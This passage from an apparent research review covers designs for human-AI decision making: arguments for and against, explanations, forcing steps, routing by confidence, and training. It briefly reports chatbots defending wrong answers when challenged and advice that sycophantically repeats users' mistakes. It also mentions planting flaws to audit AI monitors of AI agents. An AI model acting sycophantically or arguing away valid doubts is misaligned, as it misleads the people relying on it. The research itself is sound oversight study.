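*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes a design called *evaluative AI*. The assistant may rule out unlikely options, but it doesn't have to recommend an option. The user picks a hypothesis and asks for the evidence for and against it. A buyer leaning towards supplier A would see the price table on one side and the inspector's note on the other.

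Early tests had mixed results. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, found that people were more accurate when shown evidence for and against than when given a recommendation. They also relied on the AI less, though they rejected slightly more good advice. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) reports no significant improvement. In that experiment, people saw the evidence only when they asked for it, and they made little use of it.

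The largest benefit comes from a task in which people report illegal social media posts. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026), people in Germany chose which legal provision a post violated. One group of 150 saw a single highlighted provision with a short justification, while another 150 saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none highlighted. Everyone reported one post on which the AI was right and one on which it was wrong.

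| | Single recommendation | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

The 28-point difference when the AI was wrong is far too large to be due to chance, but the 4.7-point difference in the other direction could be. If both are real, the single recommendation gives better overall accuracy only when the AI is right more than about 86% of the time. The arguments helped more when the wrong provision was a plausible near miss, the kind of error a reviewer is least likely to notice unaided, than when it was unrelated to the post.

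This result has three limitations. The two posts were variants of the same case, so some people had already received correct help on a very similar post. The designs also differed in more than the arguments, because only one highlighted an answer. Removing the highlight might have achieved part of the benefit without any arguments. Finally, the accuracy tests compare the two AI designs only with each other, so they don't show whether either was better than working alone.

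In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words, some chosen to mislead. Some people had help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Overall accuracy didn't differ between the groups, but people who saw the AI's recommendation needed less evidence to say a theme was present. Knowing more about the task didn't prevent this shift. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation kept roughly the same standard as those without AI.

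This shift, which Benk and Miller call a hidden bias, isn't necessarily harmful. People working alone were reluctant to say a theme was present, so the recommendations made their errors more evenly balanced. But the shift would matter a great deal in Benk and Miller's example of an analyst identifying a criminal suspect, where a false match may be much worse than a missed one.

An assistant can also argue each side at full strength, as in a debate. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people four two-choice questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the invented language Lojban. People made a first guess, talked to GPT-3.5, then answered again. Half of them read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation.

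Final accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without them, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-3.5 alone was right 75% of the time. On the quarter of questions the model got wrong, people who had read both arguments were clearly more accurate, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

The arguments seem to have made people more sceptical without making them better at telling when to be sceptical. On average, the odds people gave to the AI's answer rose about threefold with the arguments and fivefold without them. Recchia and colleagues found no clear sign that the arguments widened the gap between people's responses to right and wrong answers. People who had read the arguments also gave less accurate final probabilities.

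The opposing cases in the DeepMind experiment had a similar weakness, since they neither helped when the AI was right nor hurt when it was wrong. People may have ignored them. They contained twice as much text as any other display, and the model had not been trained to argue both sides. Jain and colleagues also point out that in earlier research, debates between AIs helped judges mainly when the AIs had information that the judge lacked. That favours using opposing cases for a file too long for anyone to read, rather than for a few pages that the buyer could read.

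Listing the AI's top answers is a weaker way to present alternatives. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), showing the top two answers raised accuracy by 17 points when the AI was right and made no clear difference when it was wrong.

### Explanations and confidence figures

If the assistant does give an answer, an explanation may help people check it or just make it more convincing. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found both effects, on different tasks.

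In the first experiment, 27 people solved visual puzzles that asked for the missing piece of a pattern. They were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after seeing an explanation as well. Their confidence rose only when they saw the explanation, which didn't improve their accuracy further.

The result was very different for verbal reasoning. Eighty people answered ten questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from an AI that got six right.

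| What people saw | Overall accuracy | Followed the AI when it was right | Corrected it when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer and AI explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Answer and probability of each option | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

People who saw the AI's explanations did better both when its answer was right and when it was wrong, and their overall accuracy was higher than the AI's 60%. Each group had only 20 people, but the advantage in overall accuracy is too large to put down to chance. They still left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected, and because no group worked without the AI, we can't tell whether its wrong answers lowered their accuracy.

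The difference between the tasks probably depends on how easily people can check an explanation. A reader can compare each step of a written argument with the passage it refers to, but a verbal description of a pattern may be harder to follow than the pattern itself. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises five experiments with 731 people that fit this account. Explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking took less effort than solving the problem.

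An LSAT question also contains everything needed to answer it. That makes it easier than the supplier file, where the explanation "A costs less per part" is clear and matches the price table but still leads to the wrong supplier. An explanation can help readers spot a bad step in reasoning, but it is much less likely to help them notice a missing document. An assistant for this kind of work should therefore show, next to its explanation, a list of the documents it has read.

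An AI's reported confidence strongly influences people, even when it is unrelated to accuracy. Warren's participants used 63% of the AI's predictions when it reported high certainty and 47% when it reported low certainty, although the researchers had arranged for it to be wrong equally often in both cases. Replacing the usual explanation with one about the sources of the AI's uncertainty made no clear difference to how many wrong predictions people accepted, and some people found the new explanation confusing.

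Accurate confidence scores aren't enough either. The DeepMind fact-checker's scores matched its accuracy fairly well, and on the 280 hardest sentences they were barely above 50%. People who saw its verdict with that score still did worse than unaided people when the verdict was wrong. An organisation should check that the scores are accurate before displaying them, but it also has to test whether staff act on them sensibly.

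### Before or after the person commits

A *cognitive forcing function* is a step, such as a checklist or a compulsory pause, that makes a person think before accepting a suggestion. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them with 199 people. Participants looked at a picture of a meal and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them.

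In one version, people made a choice first and could update it after seeing the suggestion. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in a third, they had to click a button to see it. Taken together, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and explanation immediately, but they didn't eliminate it. People liked the most effective designs least. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking, so the average may overstate how much the designs help those who don't.

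The result doesn't hold everywhere. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations. Choosing an ingredient is a simple task with a clear answer, but when the evidence is ambiguous, an extra half-minute of thought may not give someone grounds to disagree with the AI.

People who judge the evidence first may still give way to a wrong answer from the AI, or keep their own answer when the AI is right, as the experiments on anchoring showed.

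It also matters whether people do their research before or after they see the answer. In the main experiment Recchia and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, 106 freelancers answered 48 specialist questions over several weeks. For each question, they gave a probability, saw GPT-4's answer, gave another probability, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time.

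Doing research made people more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. Overall, they shifted less towards wrong answers than towards right ones, so they had some ability to tell them apart, but not enough to move them away from the wrong ones. In their written comments, many treated finding nothing against the answer as support for it. That is sound only if a contradiction would have been easy to find, and a non-lawyer with 20 minutes to investigate the law of evidence may well miss one.

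Half of the participants also received research questions that GPT-4 had suggested for checking its own answer. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the others. Specialists reviewed the questions suggested for GPT-4's wrong answers and thought only 39% would help a non-expert reach the right answer. No group did its research before seeing the AI's answer, so the experiment can't show how much of the misplaced confidence came from seeing that answer first. An organisation could easily test this by having half of its staff search the file before they see the AI's answer.

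### When the assistant is unsure or someone challenges it

An assistant without a reliable answer can hedge, stay silent or prompt the person to look at something. *Is That Clear?* (2026) cites research in which wording such as "I'm not sure, but" made people rely less on a chatbot's answers. Hedging helps if the chatbot does it mainly when it is wrong. If it hedges every answer, people will reject good advice or stop noticing the hedges.

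People can easily misread an AI's silence, as Jabbour's clinicians may have done when the model withheld its predictions. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) describes a way to measure how silence on some tasks affects people's use of the AI's advice on others. One group gets advice on all eight tasks and the other on only six. The two extra pieces of advice are correct but sometimes of little use, so a difference between the groups reflects how people respond to the silences, not to errors. Participants also learn beforehand that the AI gives advice only when it is likely to help.

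When a person challenges a chatbot's answer, the chatbot's reply can reveal the answer's weaknesses or argue them away. Some people in Recchia's first experiment got useful information by questioning GPT-3.5. The model's initial guess was wrong in 192 cases, and people still answered correctly in 72 of them. In 40 of those 72, they had drawn out contradictions, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. In another 20, the model had given the right answer this time. GPT-4, by contrast, tended to defend its recommendation when BCG's consultants challenged it.

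In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who talked to a language model did better on hard questions than either people or the model alone. This seemed to show that questioning the model works, but Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and found a different pattern for factual questions. In 399 attempts, people were most accurate when they sent no messages, and they sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up with the right answer and 5.6 when they didn't.

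The researchers suggest that people answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the others. That strategy would outperform both the person alone and the model alone, even if nobody caught a mistake. It would stop working once the model knew everything the person did. But the pattern doesn't show that questioning the model did harm, because people probably asked more about harder questions. It also doesn't explain the gains on the experiment's other task, which involved stories too long to read in the time allowed. On that task, conversation length had no clear relationship with accuracy.

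When a user challenges its recommendation, the assistant might do better to ask a question or show a document than to argue again. *Is That Clear?* cites evidence that questions designed to make people reason about a chatbot's answer help them spot flawed claims. If the buyer doubts the recommendation of supplier A, the assistant could ask whether the prices include returns, or open the inspector's report. It would be worth testing this approach against an assistant that restates its case, mainly by measuring how accurately people judge when the AI is wrong.

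### What caution costs

Slower designs have to prevent enough errors to justify the extra time. Benk and Miller's participants took 48.5 seconds per puzzle when they explored the evidence and 28.9 seconds when they saw only a recommendation, but exploring the evidence did not improve overall accuracy. Participants took longer with every DeepMind display than when working alone, and they took longest with search results that lacked the selected quotations.

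Suppose staff handle 100 reports and the AI is wrong on 20. At the rates measured in the experiment on illegal posts, showing arguments for and against would produce roughly 5.6 more right answers on those 20 and 3.8 fewer on the other 80. It would also take an extra 53 minutes if the delay were the same for every post, or about half an hour for each additional right answer overall. If the AI were wrong on 40, that would fall to about six minutes. The slower design is therefore worth the extra time for difficult reports but not for routine ones, unless a wrong answer would have very serious consequences.

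People may work around a design that annoys them, for example by entering a random first answer to reveal the AI's. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can itself lower performance. But people can also like designs that work well. On the LSAT questions, the AI explanations that produced the highest accuracy also received the highest ratings for clarity.

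Under-reliance is harder to notice than annoyance, because people don't usually complain about good advice they ignored. A trial of a cautious display therefore has to report users' accuracy both when the AI is right and when it is wrong.

### Matching the display to the cause

| Cause of harm | Display to try | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance without checking | Quoted evidence for and against, in the same window, with no verdict | Moderate. It helped fact-checkers on hard items, but not more practised ones. |
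| Anchoring | A recorded first judgement before the AI's answer appears | Mixed. It can reduce over-reliance, but the protection may not last and people may ignore good advice. |
| Selective reading | Arguments for and against each option, with none highlighted | Mixed. One large gain when the AI was wrong, but other tests found no gain in accuracy. None measured how people read each piece of evidence. |
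| Counting shared evidence twice | A list of what the AI read, next to its answer | Weak. The case for it rests on theory. |
| Faulty reasoning that sounds convincing | An explanation that people can check against the source | Moderate for short texts that contain all the evidence, weak for long files. |
| Misreading the AI's silence or uncertainty | A plain statement that the AI has no answer, with a prompt to assess the case | Weak. Clinicians may have misread missing predictions despite an explanation. |
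| Persuasion when challenged | A relevant document or question instead of a restated argument | Weak. Prompting questions have helped, but not yet in a direct comparison. |

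## Choosing whether the person, the AI or both decide

With any of those displays, the person who makes the final decision has seen some of the AI's output. An organisation could instead keep the AI out of the decision, let the AI decide alone, or keep the person's and the AI's judgements separate until both are final.

| Arrangement | At the factory | When it tends to be most accurate |
|---|---|---|
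| Person alone | The buyer decides without the assistant | The buyer is more accurate than the assistant, and bad advice would cost more than good advice would gain |
| AI alone | The assistant's choice stands | The assistant is more accurate, and the buyer is rarely right where it is wrong |
| AI as adviser | The buyer sees the assistant's choice, then decides | The two make different mistakes, and the buyer can tell good advice from bad |
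| Routing | Each file goes to the buyer or to the assistant | The two make different mistakes, and something known beforehand shows which of them to use |
| Independent judgements combined | Both choose separately, and a rule settles disagreements | The two are about equally accurate and make different mistakes |

How much the person's and the AI's mistakes overlap matters as much as how accurate each is. Suppose a buyer working alone picks the right one of two suppliers in 80 of 100 files, and the assistant does so in 85. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are right on 68 files, only the buyer is right on 12, only the assistant is right on 17, and both are wrong on 3. Someone who always knew which of them to believe would get 97 right. But if the assistant is also right on all 80 files the buyer gets right, the buyer can't correct any of the assistant's mistakes, and choosing between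 their answers can get at most 85 right.

The ceiling is therefore AI-alone accuracy plus the share of files on which only the person is right. To find that share, an organisation needs the person's and the AI's separate answers to the same files, which the test described earlier produces.

### Who is better alone?

The 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues mostly covers AI as an adviser, since a person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems studied. It analyzes 370 effects from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people and AI working together performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone. Together they did 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone when people were better than the AI, but 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

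A person and an AI together tend to do better than either alone when the person is the better of the two, but not when the AI is. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest this is because people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. A simpler explanation may be that people who see advice tend to keep most of their own answers and take some of the AI's, so they improve somewhat. If they were already better than the AI, any improvement puts them ahead of what either did alone, but if they were worse, it isn't enough to overtake the AI.

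In the datasets pooled in *Beyond AI advice*, people who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 34% of the time when it was right and kept their own answer 80% of the time when it was wrong. At those rates, the buyer in the example would get about 83 files right, which is more than the 80 the buyer would get alone but fewer than the assistant's 85.

The review also found that a person and an AI working together scored 0.27 below the better of the two alone when choosing from a fixed set of options, but 0.19 above when creating something, such as a text or an image. The gain on creative tasks could be due to chance, since it rests on only 34 effects, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant. Most evaluative tasks involve choosing between options, so the 0.27 shortfall is the relevant figure.

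*AutoAnalysis*, the follow-up on generative AI by Vaccaro and colleagues, covers almost entirely different experiments and is less encouraging on one point. People with AI did much better than people alone when the AI was the stronger of the two, but not when the person was. An expert who outperforms the tool may therefore gain little from it, so any test should include the person working alone.

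The newer analysis also found better results when the person and the AI did different parts of the job. The researchers call this finding exploratory, because experiments that divide the work may differ from the others in many ways. The 2024 review had only three such experiments, too few to tell whether dividing the work helps. At the factory, the assistant might calculate the cost per usable part while the buyer decides which documents to believe.

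### Keeping the two judgements apart

*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) notes that outperforming both the person and the AI is well documented when their independent judgements are combined statistically, but much less well understood when the person reacts to the AI's output.

*Beyond AI advice* describes a simple way to combine human and AI decisions, called a *hybrid confirmation tree*. A second person decides whenever the first person and the AI disagree.

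In the example of the 100 supplier files, a second buyer could settle disagreements between the first buyer and the assistant. Suppose the second buyer is also right 80% of the time and makes mistakes that are unrelated to anyone else's. When the assistant is right, at least one buyer agrees with it 96% of the time, which makes the majority right. When the assistant is wrong, both buyers are right and outvote it 64% of the time. With the assistant right on 85 files, the majority would be right on about 91 (81.6 + 9.6). The second buyer would only have to look at the 29 files where the first buyer and the assistant disagree.

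For two-option questions with unrelated mistakes, if *h* is unaided accuracy and *a* is AI-alone accuracy, the general formula is:

accuracy = *a*·(1 − (1 − *h*)²) + (1 − *a*)·*h*²

This beats a person alone whenever the AI is better than a coin toss. Beating the AI alone is harder. It requires

(*h* / (1 − *h*))² > *a* / (1 − *a*)

The arrangement beats the assistant when the square of the person's odds of being right exceeds the AI's odds. Buyers who are right 80% of the time have odds of 4 to 1, so the arrangement beats any assistant with odds below 16 to 1, or about 94% accuracy. For buyers who are right 70% of the time, the limit falls to 84%, and people who are barely better than chance add almost nothing.

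Real mistakes do overlap, however. The researchers simulated the arrangement with answers that people had already given in ten datasets, which included skin cancer, colonoscopy, fake reviews and rearrest predictions. Its advantage over AI advice ranged from 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled figure of 4.45. Their pooled rates imply roughly the following for every 100 cases:

| | Cases | Right with AI as adviser | Right with a second person settling disagreements |
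|---|---|---|---|
| Person and AI both right | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| Only the AI right | 21 | 7.1 | 14.9 |
| Only the person right | 13 | 10.4 | 6.1 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 73.5 | 77 |

The AI alone was also right about 77% of the time. On average, then, the second person makes up for the accuracy lost when people ignore good advice, but does no better than letting the AI decide. Results varied by dataset, and where people with AI advice already beat the AI alone, the second person raised accuracy further.

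The gain is smaller than in the factory example because the second person often makes the same mistake as the AI. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the second person sided with the AI 53% of the time, presumably because many of those cases were hard.

Independence therefore doesn't protect accuracy when the AI is wrong. Compared with people working alone, the vote was about 16 points more accurate when the AI was right and 17 points less accurate when it was wrong. The vote improves overall accuracy if the AI is right more than about 52% of the time, as nearly any useful AI is. But a team whose job is to catch an AI's mistakes would do better with one unaided person than with this vote.

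Choosing who decides led to more accurate decisions than giving people AI advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons. Accuracy was about the same in two and lower in three. As the formula would predict, all three were in the hotel-review task, where people alone were right 51% of the time.

The second opinions also cost money. The first person and the AI disagreed on 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset, so 100 cases needed 122 to 149 human judgements. It makes sense to give the disputed cases to the most accurate people. Compared with using AI advice, the least accurate third of participants did 17 points better when a top performer settled their disagreements with the AI, and about 1 point worse when another weak performer did. Nobody in the simulation knew that a case was in dispute, though. A senior doctor who knows that a colleague and an AI disagree might look more carefully,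 or might guess which answer came from the AI and defer to it.

### Sending each case to one or the other

Routing avoids the second opinion if there is a way to tell in advance whose answer to use, usually the AI's confidence. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* reports a test of routing by confidence on questions about specialist knowledge, facts, long texts and deception. Three people answered each question without help, and the researchers used the majority answer.

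On the 952 questions held back for testing, people were right 49.9% of the time and the AI, GPT-5-mini, 68.9%. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions, compared with about 15% if the mistakes of people and the AI had been unrelated. Even always choosing the right answer when either the person or the AI had it would therefore have been right on only about 78% of questions.

The best routing rule reached 69.3%, 0.4 points above the AI alone. That gain is about four questions, and the experiment was far too small to distinguish it from chance. The rules sent at least 93% of questions to the AI, whose confidence was similar whether it was right or wrong. On the deception tasks, its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. In Shi and colleagues' work, routing averaged 0.3 points below the better of the person and the AI.

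Some of the missed opportunities followed a pattern. In one set of deception tasks, people noticed attempts to manipulate someone, while the AI noticed technical threats. In another, people spotted signs familiar from everyday fraud, while the AI found sabotage hidden in routine operations. Choosing who decides based on the kind of threat might therefore work better than choosing based on confidence. However, the researchers found these patterns by reading the answers afterwards. Their participants were members of the public, and experts might have corrected the AI more often.

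A larger experiment had better results. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky asked people to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. People could search the web, but the AI, GPT-4o, could not. It gave a probability that each statement was true. The researchers had adjusted these probabilities so that, for example, about 70% of the statements rated 70% likely were true.

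First, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements while seeing the AI's probability that each statement was true. The researchers plotted how often people were right at each probability. They could then compare this curve with the accuracy of following the AI, which is 90% for a statement rated either 90% or 10% likely to be true.

People were more accurate than the AI when its probability was near 50%, and less accurate when it was further away. At 50%, following the AI would be right half the time, but people were right 62% of the time. The best policy was to let the AI decide whenever its probability was below 33% or above 69%, and to let people decide the other cases.

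Economists call such a curve a *sufficient statistic* because it contains all the information about people's behaviour needed to choose the best policy. This is true only if accuracy depends on the probability people see and not on how the designer chose what to show them. The researchers tested this by predicting how several policies would perform, then trying them on new participants, who made 80,000 judgements.

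| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's probabilities | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's probability for every statement | 72.3% |
| People, with only three levels of AI probability | 72.5% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when it is fairly sure, otherwise people without its probability | 74.7% |
| AI when it is fairly sure, otherwise people with its probability | 74.9% |

The predictions from the first stage were all within 1.6 points of the results. People without the AI did slightly better than predicted, probably because the statements the AI was sure about were also a little easier for people.

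Routing, in which the AI decided the statements it was sure about and people judged the rest, beat the AI alone by 1.6 points, a difference too large to be chance. Showing people the AI's probability for the remaining statements made no measurable difference to accuracy. Averaged over all statements, including the automated ones, people spent 16 seconds per statement without the probability, 20 with it, and 45 when they judged every statement with the AI's help.

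Agarwal and colleagues also looked at why people did worse than the AI on statements where it was confident. They estimate that people gave the AI's probability nearly the right weight but trusted their own research too much. Correcting that overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting their view of the AI would have added only 0.1. Telling such people that the AI is reliable would help little. An earlier study of radiologists found the reverse, so an organisation can't assume that its experts will behave like these participants.

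Together, the experiments suggest a check to make before adopting routing. An organisation can sort its old files by the AI's confidence and compare the accuracy of the AI and unaided staff in each group. If staff are more accurate in the low-confidence group, routing could work. If the AI is more accurate in every group, or its confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, routing by confidence would not help.

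### Will better models end the problem?

Some people expect better models to remove the harm, and conclude that we should let the AI decide wherever it is more accurate. Others reply that people will no longer catch the errors that remain, and that accountability and independent checks need a person who can disagree with the AI.

The most direct evidence for leaving more decisions to the AI comes from Agarwal and colleagues. They ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, on 5,000 of their statements and used the curve from 2024 to predict how well people would do with its help. With web search, Sol alone was right 86.4% of the time. The best policy would still give people 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, but its gain over the AI alone would shrink from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4.

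If people kept the final say on every statement, accuracy would be 83.0%. That is far better than people managed alone, so AI assistance would no longer make them worse in the sense used so far. But it is 3.4 percentage points lower than letting Sol decide.

Even this probably makes the people look better than they were. The researchers checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors and found that in 12 the answer key was wrong or the statement was ambiguous. If those 20 are typical, Sol's real error rate was closer to 5% than 14%, which left people very little to correct.

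Nobody has tested this prediction by giving people Sol's help on this task, and they may respond differently to a model that is usually right. The statements came from a public encyclopedia that Sol could search, so the prediction doesn't extend to tasks where the AI lacks the document that settles the question.

The claim that people stop catching errors also has support. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, raters who saw candidate answers caught far fewer of the AI's mistakes. Agarwal's participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it gave a probability of 50%. But the researchers estimate that seeing the AI's probability made the evidence from people's own research only about 3 points less accurate on statements the AI rated as probably false, and made almost no difference on the rest. No experiment has followed the same staff through successive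 models to see whether they catch a smaller share of errors as the AI improves.

Even if staff catch a smaller share of a better AI's errors, the total number of errors can still fall. Suppose an AI is wrong on 15% of cases and staff catch 60% of those errors, leaving 6% of decisions wrong. A new model is wrong on only 3%, but staff grow careless and catch 20% of its errors, leaving 2.4% of decisions wrong. The change does more harm than good only if the average remaining error is more than two and a half times as harmful as before. That is possible in medicine or safety work, where the remaining errors may be missed cases of a rare disease or disguised sabotage, but it needs evidence from the task in question.

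Routing by confidence sends people only the cases on which the AI is unsure, so they never see the ones where it is confident but wrong. An organisation that automates the confident cases needs people to judge a random sample of them without seeing the AI's answer.

There is a stronger case for independent checks than for giving a person the last word. Shi and colleagues measured how much mistakes overlapped, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The overlap was 0.41 between people and an AI, and 0.60 between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. At least with those two models, a second AI was therefore a less independent check than unaided people.

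Accuracy figures alone can't settle who should decide, because accountability also matters. *Beyond AI advice* points out that a human expert can be held legally and ethically responsible in a way that an algorithm can't, and that the European AI Act calls for human oversight of high-stakes uses. A society may reasonably accept a few more errors in exchange for having someone who must answer for them. But a doctor or auditor who signs whatever the AI recommends takes the blame without checking the AI's work. An organisation can measure whether people are really checking by looking at how often they decide correctly when the AI is wrong.

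In the pooled figures from *Beyond AI advice*, the AI was wrong in about 23 of every 100 cases, and a person who hadn't seen its answer disagreed with it in 13 of those 23. The second person's vote then overruled the first person in about seven of those 13. This suggests that where an AI error would have serious consequences, a disagreement should lead to a proper investigation, with time to review the whole file, rather than another quick opinion.

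## Preparing users and checking performance after launch

Time to review the whole file helps only if the reviewer can recognise the AI's error. A general warning that AI makes mistakes seems to do little to prepare people. The doctors in Pakistan did worse with flawed advice despite 20 hours of AI training, and DeepMind's raters over-relied on wrong verdicts despite several warnings. BCG's prompting overview may have made consultants less accurate.

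### Training and warnings

These results leave open whether training helps. All the doctors in Pakistan took the course, for instance, so nobody knows how they would have done without it. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026) describes a more direct test of AI-literacy training, in which people ranked items for a survival scenario with an AI's help. The training had no measurable effect on their final accuracy. The only clear predictor was how accurate they had been before the AI helped.

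In the same experiment, the assistant's advice often repeated people's own mistakes, and the larger the share of their mistakes it repeated, the worse their final rankings were. Warnings about AI may not cover this kind of error. A buyer who wants a second opinion should therefore ask for it before telling the assistant which supplier they favour.

More specific preparation might work better. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that benchmark scores mean little to most users, and suggest simple summaries of how a system is likely to perform. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) distinguishes general disclaimers from descriptions of the kinds of cases an AI gets wrong. A buyer who reads "This assistant often misses notes that contradict a price table" knows what to look for, unlike one who reads only "AI can be wrong."

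Cusacovich and colleagues note that AI support may help doctors more when they have had AI-literacy training. But that improvement could come entirely from doctors accepting more good advice.

### Practice with hidden errors

People may learn more when they miss an error and then find out about it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people who knew some Python to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent, an AI that writes and edits code. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the automatic checks because of an error in two others, and passed them despite a hidden error in the remaining two. The researchers told participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions. After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done, then completed the other three.

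| What people did about hidden errors | First round (36 tasks) | Second round (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the automatic checks | 92% | 91% |
| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 50% | 63% |
| Produced evidence that revealed the error | 42% | 57% |
| Recognised the error | 31% | 54% |
| Fixed the error | 28% | 51% |

The last row includes two errors that people fixed without a targeted check.

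In one task, the agent's billing program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't necessarily reveal this, but anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would see that the balance wasn't zero. In five of the 71 tasks, people produced evidence like this and still didn't realise that the code was wrong.

People checked about as often in both rounds but fixed nearly twice as many errors in the second. Everyone received feedback between rounds, so the experiment can't separate the effect of feedback from that of practice. One participant said failing a task had made them suspect a trap. In ordinary work, staff might not have that suspicion unless they know some items are tests.

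The extra caution may also fade quickly. People fixed a hidden error in 12 of 24 tasks when it came straight after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure is weak evidence because it comes from only six people, but it is a reason to prefer occasional planted errors to a single training day.

Subject knowledge seems to matter more than experience with the tool. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology trainees, also found much less automation bias among those with more medical training. The simulation used realistic invented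 cases, so a hospital could run this kind of practice without putting patients at risk.

### Teachers who reviewed an AI's grades

The programmers knew that they were working with an AI. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested whether that knowledge itself affects reviewers. The researchers showed 1,339 teachers in Greece a student's exercise with a wrong grade of 5 out of 10. They told some teachers that a colleague had given the grade and others that an AI had. The teachers could see which of the student's five answers were correct, so they could work out the fair grade, which was 8 in one version of the exercise and 2 in the other. Each teacher then gave their own grade.

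When the grade was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up 1.39 points from the fair grade on average, compared with 1.59 for those who thought it came from an AI, a difference of 0.2 points, or 14%. The published figure of 22% is based on a difference of 0.3 points, which the researchers estimated after adjusting for where the teachers worked and other characteristics. They measured how far each final grade was from the fair one, so the 22% doesn't mean that 22% fewer teachers corrected the AI.

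When the grade was too generous, the AI label made no clear difference, but teachers were no better at correcting these grades. They ended up 1.93 points from the fair grade with the colleague label and 1.81 with the AI label.

The label is therefore only part of the problem. Even when teachers thought a colleague had made the mistake, they left nearly half of the original three-point error uncorrected in the harsh version and more than half in the generous one. No group graded the exercise without seeing the 5, so we can't tell how much of the remaining error came from anchoring and how much from disagreement about what the answers deserved.

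Goulas and colleagues argue that teachers deferred to the harsh AI because strictness made it seem competent. But teachers rated the AI's ability below a colleague's in both versions, and they gave these ratings after choosing their own grades. The evidence that the label affected harsh grades is much stronger than the evidence for this explanation. As Megalokonomou told PsyPost, distrusting the AI didn't make the teachers more vigilant (Dolan, 2026, *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*).

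The label had a clear effect among younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology, but not among the others. The uncertainty ranges for some of these groups overlap, so these differences aren't a good basis for choosing reviewers. Professional experience also offers only partial protection. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors who saw a wrong AI label on a question about tutoring answered incorrectly 66% of the time, compared with 75.5% for online workers.

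Megalokonomou and her colleagues are developing a training programme for teachers. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, she says the programme should show people how and when their own judgement is likely to fail, because telling them that AI can be wrong isn't enough.

### A monitoring routine

Confidence was as poor a guide to accuracy in the programming study as in the video experiment. In 34 of the 43 cases where people missed a hidden error, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Asking people how thoroughly they had checked was more useful, at least for comparing the same person's answers across tasks. The 16 people who fixed one hidden error and missed the other rated their checking, on average, almost a point higher on the task they got right.

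Planted errors provide a direct measure. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes them for companies where AI monitors already do most of the reviewing of AI agents' work. The company would plant flaws, such as a hidden security hole in some code, and count how many got past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. The same idea works for a purchasing office or a hospital department, as part of a routine with four steps:

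1. **Keep a random sample of ordinary items for people to judge without the AI.** Save the AI's answers to these items without showing them to anyone. When the correct answers become available, the sample will give current figures for both unaided and AI-alone accuracy.
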